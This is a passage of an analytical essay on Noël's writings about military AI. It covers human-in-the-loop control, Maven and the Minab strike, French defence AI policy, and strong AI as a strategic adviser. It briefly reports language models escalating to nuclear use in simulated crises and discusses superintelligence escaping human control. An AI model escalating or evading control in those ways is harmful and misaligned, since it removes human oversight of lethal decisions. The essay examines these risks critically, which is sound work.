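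People could still add more in war than in chess, where the rules are fixed and the whole board is visible. Johnson, in a 2022 critique of automating the OODA loop, stresses the role of human perception, emotion and rules of thumb in orientation when a situation is new. This is a good reason to involve people in planning, but it has less bearing on whether they should approve each shot. The amateurs' method would also be of little use against an opponent that was itself a machine and had no personality to study.

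Noël is also unclear about whether his shepherd is in the loop or on it. In the study, he first writes that the human must be inside the loop, and a page later that the human is "no longer in the loop but on the loop". In the article, he puts the human back inside. By the usual definitions, a shepherd who authorises robots in advance to destroy anything hostile is on the loop, and sometimes he is not even on it. In the article, Noël allows a robot to fire without reporting first, so as not to distract its leader, who cannot stop a shot he does not know about. The leader's only control over that shot is through the rules he set earlier, much as in the "automatic special" mode of Aegis.

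Noël foresees another objection, that the shepherd's control will be an illusion because he can act only on the information that the AI selects for him. His reply, which is more a hope than an answer, is that the relationship will be balanced because each side will contribute its strengths. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had a minute, a working console and the authority to hold fire, but the console showed the Tornado as a missile. The British inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. A shepherd therefore needs information from outside his flock, and Noël does not provide for this.

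Noël says flocking will have to wait until the robots are much more reliable and their leaders understand the algorithms. Even so, Hawley gives a strong reason to doubt his preference for flocking. Hawley describes a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation, where the machine still needs a person at critical moments but the person has been watching for too long to step in well. Flocking falls in that middle ground unless the robots become very reliable.

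### Ukraine, Iran and the deadline

On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken an enemy position with only robots and drones, for the first time in history. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who runs Ifri's centre on the geopolitics of technology, opens her article in *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026) with this case. People can still make every decision in such an assault, from a shelter some distance away. She also cites a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said in June that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. Both claims should be treated with some caution, since a wartime president and an arms maker have reasons to advertise such successes.

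The war with Iran is a more important test, because there the machines advised people rather than replacing them. In the American and Israeli campaign of February and March 2026, forces using Maven struck more than 900 targets in 12 hours, according to de Roucy-Rochegonde. That is an average of one every 48 seconds, although many people were working at once. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls.

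The causes are still disputed. De Roucy-Rochegonde cites Amnesty International, which blamed outdated intelligence that no AI program had flagged. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) cites press reports in which American officials also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

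De Roucy-Rochegonde treats Minab as a case where people trusted a machine instead of checking the facts. That is plausible but unproven, since armed forces bombed the wrong buildings because of old information long before AI. Her broader argument does not depend on this reading. She thinks people may soon lose control of whole parts of military operations because they have too much data to examine, too little time, and no way to see how the AI reached its recommendation. They then tend to approve what it proposes and keep only a "residual" veto. Israel's Lavender program, she writes, left operators only a few dozen seconds to approve a target.

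That is no more time than the Patriot crew had, yet no missile was heading for the people who approved Lavender's targets. This suggests that who decides should depend on what sets the deadline, rather than on a fixed point on Mindell's scale. If the deadline comes from an enemy missile, as it does for Aegis, people have to decide beforehand, through the rules they give the machine. Attackers who set their own deadline are responsible for any lack of time to check. Delay can let a moving target escape, and the same campaign killed 14 of the 15 most senior figures in the Iranian regime. A school can't move, so checking it first doesn't carry that risk.

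The distinction would be harder to keep in a war between two powers with equally good AI, because the faster one side acted, the less time the other would have to decide. De Roucy-Rochegonde notes that Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to hesitate during the Cuban missile crisis, and fears that their successors might have minutes or seconds. She also cites an experiment by Kenneth Payne in which three advanced language models played 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and the models tried to de-escalate after an enemy strike only 18 per cent of the time. These results are a good reason to keep such models away from nuclear decisions, but the experiment tested the models' judgement and offers little evidence about the effect of speed.

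### What automation does to soldiers and citizens

Whichever model prevails, Noël expects a military revolution to involve fewer soldiers, who would leave robots the most dangerous tasks, such as being the first to enter an area under heavy fire. Ideas of heroism would also change, as people would admire soldiers further from the violence partly for using only as much force as the situation required.

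De Roucy-Rochegonde is less hopeful. She cites research on armed drones suggesting that distance makes people less sensitive to killing, which would weaken the restraint Noël expects. She also quotes forecasts of how far robots will replace soldiers. In 2024 Mark Milley, formerly the most senior American military officer, predicted that robots would make up 25 to 30 per cent of American forces by 2039.

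Noël's main fear is that citizens who leave their defence to algorithms will lose interest in war, as in Machiavelli's Italy. It is too early to test this. Ukraine uses robots heavily, but its people can hardly ignore a war in their own country. The campaign against Iran is closer to what he had in mind, but it is too recent to show a change in attitudes that would take years.

Machiavelli's mercenaries also resemble the companies that supply military AI. In March 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on the military use of its models. De Roucy-Rochegonde concludes that a private company had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability. The designation shows that the state could retaliate, but a government that depends on such suppliers has given up some control over how it fights.

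Some of the technology is also spreading beyond states. According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, ten non-state armed groups had access to armed drones in 2010, and 469 used them in attacks in 2025. Many of these drones may contain little AI, but their spread contrasts with Noël's example of cannon, which only states could afford.

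## How much should states stake on AI, and what would strong AI change?

Noël calls heavy investment in military AI a bet, because a government has to commit the money before it knows how fast the technology will improve. If the hoped-for progress comes, he thinks the armies that can absorb it will dominate the others. If it comes late, the armies that invested will have given up other equipment, when ordinary methods would often have been enough for the traditional problems of war. To show how large the possible gain is, he compares AI to the engine, which replaced horses within a few decades after armies had used them for three thousand years.

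### China's chance to start level

The 1991 Gulf War alarmed China's leaders, who saw that they lacked the equipment and doctrine to compete with the United States. From 1993 they prepared for "local high-technology wars" and slowly narrowed the gap. In Noël's account, AI opened a new competition in which they started level with the United States. When the program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game go, Chinese officers took it as proof that a machine could devise winning strategies alone. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI innovation by 2030.

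"The same starting line" overstates China's position, since Noël also says that American companies dominated research. He thought China's advantages were political will, close ties between companies and the state, and employees who could not protest against their company's work, as Google's did over Project Maven in 2018. But as Noël wrote in *What is Digital Power?* (2019), Beijing also punishes companies that stray from the Communist Party's line, because it prefers political stability to innovation. State control that helps an army obtain discoveries may also reduce their number.

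### Reasons to hold back

Noël thought AI progress might stall again, as it had during at least two "winters", in the 1970s and at the end of the 1980s, when promising approaches led nowhere. Researchers had needed fifty years to turn the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1957, into deep learning. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, seemed to be ending. Even Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, was suggesting that researchers abandon back-propagation, the method neural networks use to learn from their errors.

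No third AI winter has come, and the leading models of 2026 still learn by back-propagation. The programs Noël described in 2018 each did one task, whereas a single language model can now translate, write software and solve hard mathematical problems. A government that held back after 2018 for fear of a winter would have misjudged the technology. Noël's other reasons for caution have lasted better, because they concern what an army must give up for AI and what it can do with the technology.

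When Noël wrote, nobody had a detailed model of what it would cost to put AI into the armed forces. The costs he lists are data storage, network security, writing and updating software, and replacing whatever becomes obsolete. On a fixed budget, an army would have to give up other equipment or provide AI to only some levels of command.

He also cites Stephen Biddle, who argued during the debates on the RMA that well-trained troops with slightly older equipment were preferable to less well-trained troops with the latest. On land, the tactical problems have hardly changed since the early twentieth century. Attackers need cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressive fire, small units that can manoeuvre independently, and cooperation between infantry, armour and artillery. Defenders need depth and well-timed reserves. Noël accepts that better equipment widens the gap between two armies, but he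 doesn't want armies to sacrifice numbers or proven doctrine for it.

France's air force faces a version of this choice. Its fighter pilots fly about 150 hours a year, against a NATO standard of 180, and train against modern air defences mostly in simulators, according to *The Future of Air Superiority* (Gorremans and Noël, 2025). Adrien Gorremans, a French air force officer and fighter pilot, is the lead author of this Ifri study, and Noël contributed to it. Money for AI could pay for flying hours instead. But the study also recommends using AI to train aircrew, so spending on AI does not always come at the expense of training. Biddle's argument is therefore a good reason to refuse AI only when it takes money from practice rather than improving it.

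### Can AI serve a party's army?

Some American military historians believe that democracies are better at winning major wars because their citizens take the initiative more readily. Noël asks whether a country's political regime also affects how its army uses AI. The Chinese army centralises decisions and discourages initiative in the lower ranks, and modern communications have encouraged its senior commanders to micromanage. An AI's analysis might conflict with the views of Communist Party leaders, for instance by rating one of their plans as reckless. The Party might therefore limit AI to a few tasks at the front and reserve it for loyal officers higher up. Robots would be more welcome, because political commissars would have fewer soldiers to keep loyal and aggressive.

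Noël finds this picture "a little deterministic". The army will need young graduates to run its AI, and they could use the machine's "scientific" advice to argue against their superiors. Different parts of the army will adopt AI in different ways, and some Chinese generals, like some Western ones, prefer humans and machines to work together. Armies also copy methods that win, as European armies did with Napoleon's system of army corps and later with the German combination of tanks and aircraft.

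Robert Work, the champion of the Third Offset Strategy, argued that an authoritarian rival forced to adopt American methods would change its army and then its society, making war less likely. Noël ends by suggesting that AI itself could be the virus that undermines the Party's authoritarian organisation.

That is the least convincing part of his argument. In his own examples, armies adopted a rival's tactics without adopting its politics. The Soviet army, for instance, learned from the Wehrmacht and went on serving the same regime. New communications strengthened central control in the Chinese army, and AI could do the same. Micromanagement also isn't limited to one-party states. Gorremans and Noël describe a "deeply ingrained culture" of centralised command in France, where leaders have grown used to watching operations on live video feeds.

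### What should France do?

Noël gives France very little advice, and does not say how much it should spend or on what. He expected the United States and China to set the military model for decades, and said that powers such as France would have to follow to remain competitive.

On France, Noël mostly reports what others had decided. In March 2018 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, announced a gradual investment of €100 million a year in military AI and the recruitment of about 50 more specialists. Villani's report on AI named defence as one of four strategic sectors in which France and Europe should invest. The aircraft maker Dassault Aviation was leading Man Machine Teaming, a study of AI in combat aircraft. Software might monitor a pilot's fatigue and stress, remind him of a vital action he had missed, or fly him home if he lost consciousness.

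If France has to follow, it can choose only how much to stake on AI. Noël's examples of imitation suggest a cheaper policy of waiting until others have shown what works and then copying it. But waiting is risky. In one of those examples, Germany defeated France in 1940 before the French could copy its methods.

Noël's 2019 study defines digital power as the ability to exploit data to change how others behave internationally. The United States and China are the two digital superpowers, while Europe acts mainly through regulation, such as its data protection law, and struggles to find the coercive means to enforce its values. Noël doubts that Europe can easily create companies to rival the American platforms, because entry is expensive and the platforms already have large incomes. He is firmer that the state should decide what to build and let companies work out how, and that it should not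 give up part of its sovereignty for a cheaper private supplier.

The 2025 study proposes that France add uncrewed combat aircraft to its fighter fleet, now that progress in AI makes this feasible. The fleet shrank by two-thirds between 1991 and 2024, and France's plans for a major war assume that it would send 40 fighters, too few to overcome modern air defences. France has chosen a very advanced stealth drone to accompany the next version of its Rafale fighter, but Gorremans and Noël expect each drone to cost more than €100 million. They would give priority to at least 200 simpler drones at about €5 million each.

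All 200 would cost about €1 billion, the price of ten of the advanced type. The comparison makes the cheap drones look somewhat better value than they are, because their price excludes the payload. The study also acknowledges that politicians may not accept drones that decide by themselves to use force deep inside enemy defences. Gorremans had the leading role in the study, so its proposals may not all be Noël's own, though they fit his 2018 warning against sacrificing numbers to buy new technology.

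France has since gone well beyond Parly's plan. In May 2024 it created AMIAD, a defence ministry agency for AI, which had 105 people at Bruz, near Rennes, by January 2025, according to Theatrum Belli's *Audition du directeur de l’agence ministérielle pour l’intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025). The military planning law for 2024–2030 provides €2 billion for defence AI, according to a 2026 amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. That averages almost €290 million a year, nearly three times the 2018 figure. It is still modest by American standards. Noël noted in 2018 that the Pentagon had just given DARPA $2 billion, partly to persuade commanders to trust algorithms.

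The French money has to cover everything from intelligence to predictive maintenance. The amendment proposed reserving €500 million of it for AI that helps commanders, which might otherwise lose funding to more mature applications. In April 2026 deputies adopted a different amendment, *Amendement N° 450* (Pouzyreff and Vignon, 2026), which calls for AI in every part of the forces, from data collection to decision support. This is close to Noël's idea of AI as an enabler, but it leaves open which uses should come first.

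France is developing Arcadia, AI-assisted command software, as an alternative to Palantir's Maven. Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, reports that Arcadia will not enter service before the end of 2027. Maven began in 2017 as a much simpler program, so following the leaders has left France about a decade behind in this field. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reports that the head of the French armed forces nevertheless insists that France cannot rely on China or the United States to master its data.

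The procurement agency is also changing its contracts to require systems that can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, describes how the ministry uses the French company Mistral AI to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and direct a robotic unit called Pendragon. Using a French supplier reduces dependence on Washington, but the state still relies on a private company. Several allied countries will also develop and test military AI together at a centre due to open in Rennes in summer 2027, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026).

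### Advice from an unfamiliar mind

Noël thinks the real break will come when strong AI can advise leaders on strategy, drawing on vast amounts of data from many fields. He expects it to reason differently from people, who get tired, give in to group pressure and have cultural biases. His best example is a move that helped AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. The estimated chance that a human would have played it was 1 in 10,000.

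AlphaGo could only play go, so by Noël's definition it was weak AI. Unfamiliar reasoning therefore does not require strong AI, as Noël recognises. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so players can learn by the end of the game whether a strange move was good. But a general who received equally strange advice would have to risk lives to test it.

Strong AI would also probably have more human weaknesses than the study suggests when it calls advanced AI "a pure spirit". Today's language models learn from human writing and can pick up human biases. The article is more careful and says that AI will approach pure rationality without reaching it.

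Noël thinks better forecasts could tempt governments into preventive war. After the 1991 Gulf War, American planners hoped to paralyse an enemy by calculating how a strike on one part of its system would affect the rest. General James Mattis rejected this approach in 2008 because he thought war too chaotic for such predictions. Noël suggests that strong AI might do better, though it would not abolish chaos. He compares it to a weather service that gives the probability of distant events and becomes more accurate as they approach. Strong AI might predict wars before they started, as the psychics in Philip K. Dick's *Minority Report* predict murders, and governments might send troops to prevent them.

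The comparison with the weather is imperfect because a country that expects a preventive attack may arm itself or strike first, whereas a storm does not change course in response to a forecast. If the attack goes ahead, nobody can check whether the predicted war would have happened. Noël rightly insists that politicians must still take responsibility for the decision, but they would have to answer for a forecast they could not test.

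Fights between AIs could also escalate by accident. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other until a biology book was listed at $23,698,655.93. Noël thinks armies may be less exposed to such spirals than financial markets, because each country would adapt its own algorithms. He also notes that traders place their computers close to the exchange to save fractions of a second. If automated forces fought at that speed, an attacker commanding his machines from far away could lose to a well-equipped defender nearby. This is hard to reconcile with Noël's forecast that AI will favour attack.

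### Would generals still have a job?

Noël bases his largest claim about strong AI on Clausewitz's trinity, his description of war as the interaction of three elements. The people contribute passion, the government contributes reason, and the general and his army contribute courage, talent and the free play of the mind amid chance.

Noël argues that strong AI would make generals less useful and reduce their role. It would update its advice as conditions changed, like a satnav responding to traffic, and generals who ignored it would do worse. It would limit the effects of chance, and automation would leave less room for courage. Machines would act as the army's main strategists and bring political reason into it. Politicians and soldiers would then share one method, and politics would control even the smallest tactical details. Governments would use only as much violence as their aims required.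 The study concludes that war would continue without warriors.

A satnav can offer a fast route or a cheap one, but somebody has to choose between them, just as a commander has to choose between, for instance, losing more soldiers and taking longer to win. Politicians could not settle every such choice in advance, so someone would have to interpret their wishes as the battle changed. Noël gives this job to the machine and assumes that it would translate political aims perfectly. The satnav example supports only the much weaker assumption that a machine can give good advice.

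An enemy would try to make the AI fail, which other drivers don't do to a satnav, and might have strong AI as well. Each side's best plan would then depend on what the other did, which would bring back some of the uncertainty that Noël expects machines to reduce. Noël also leaves out the people's passions. An angry public, or an enemy who refuses to give up, could push the violence past the level a government had calculated.

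Frank Hoffman, a former Marine at the US National Defense University, takes the opposite view. He argues that as long as people direct wars, write the code and maintain the machines, war will remain an instrument of policy and will still involve violence, human factors and chance. Noël largely agrees for the short and medium term, and points out that Hoffman was writing about weak AI.

Noël and Hoffman disagree less than they seem to. In Noël's own scenario, war is still an instrument of policy, even more completely than in Hoffman's. It also still fits the definition Noël begins with, Clausewitz's act of violence to make an enemy submit to one's will. A change in who exercises judgement in war would be enormous for armies, but it does not show that the nature of war would change.

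### Extinction, and the barriers against it

The study opens with predictions that machines will overtake humanity, including Stephen Hawking's fears and Ray Kurzweil's forecast that it would happen around 2030. Noël is wary of such stories, which he says repeat an old pattern in which people are punished for imitating God, as in the legends of the Golem and Frankenstein. He also cites Ganascia's suspicion that such talk serves the interests of some companies. Noël wants a more objective discussion of the short and medium term. He ends by speculating about cyborgs and greatly extended lives, and suggests that science fiction may be the best guide to future war.

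At the end of the article, Noël writes that strong AI or superintelligence could endanger humanity in the longer term if progress continues. People would then have to set up technological, conceptual, operational and organisational barriers to make extinction less likely, as nuclear strategists did.

The two positions are compatible, since companies can exploit a real danger. But the article takes the danger much more seriously, and Noël does not explain the change. AI's progress since then makes it harder to leave the subject to novelists. Hinton, whose doubts about deep learning Noël had cited as a reason for caution, has warned publicly since 2023 that AI could become more intelligent than people and escape their control.

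Noël names four kinds of barrier but gives no example of any, and the nuclear comparison is of limited help. Nuclear strategists dealt with weapons that had no aims of their own, and they could usually assume that the other side's leaders wanted to survive. With superintelligence, the barriers might have to restrain the machine itself. Rival states would also have to accept limits on a technology that each hoped would give it an advantage. But Noël also advises that France must keep up with the United States and China, and he does not say how a state could do that while accepting such limits.
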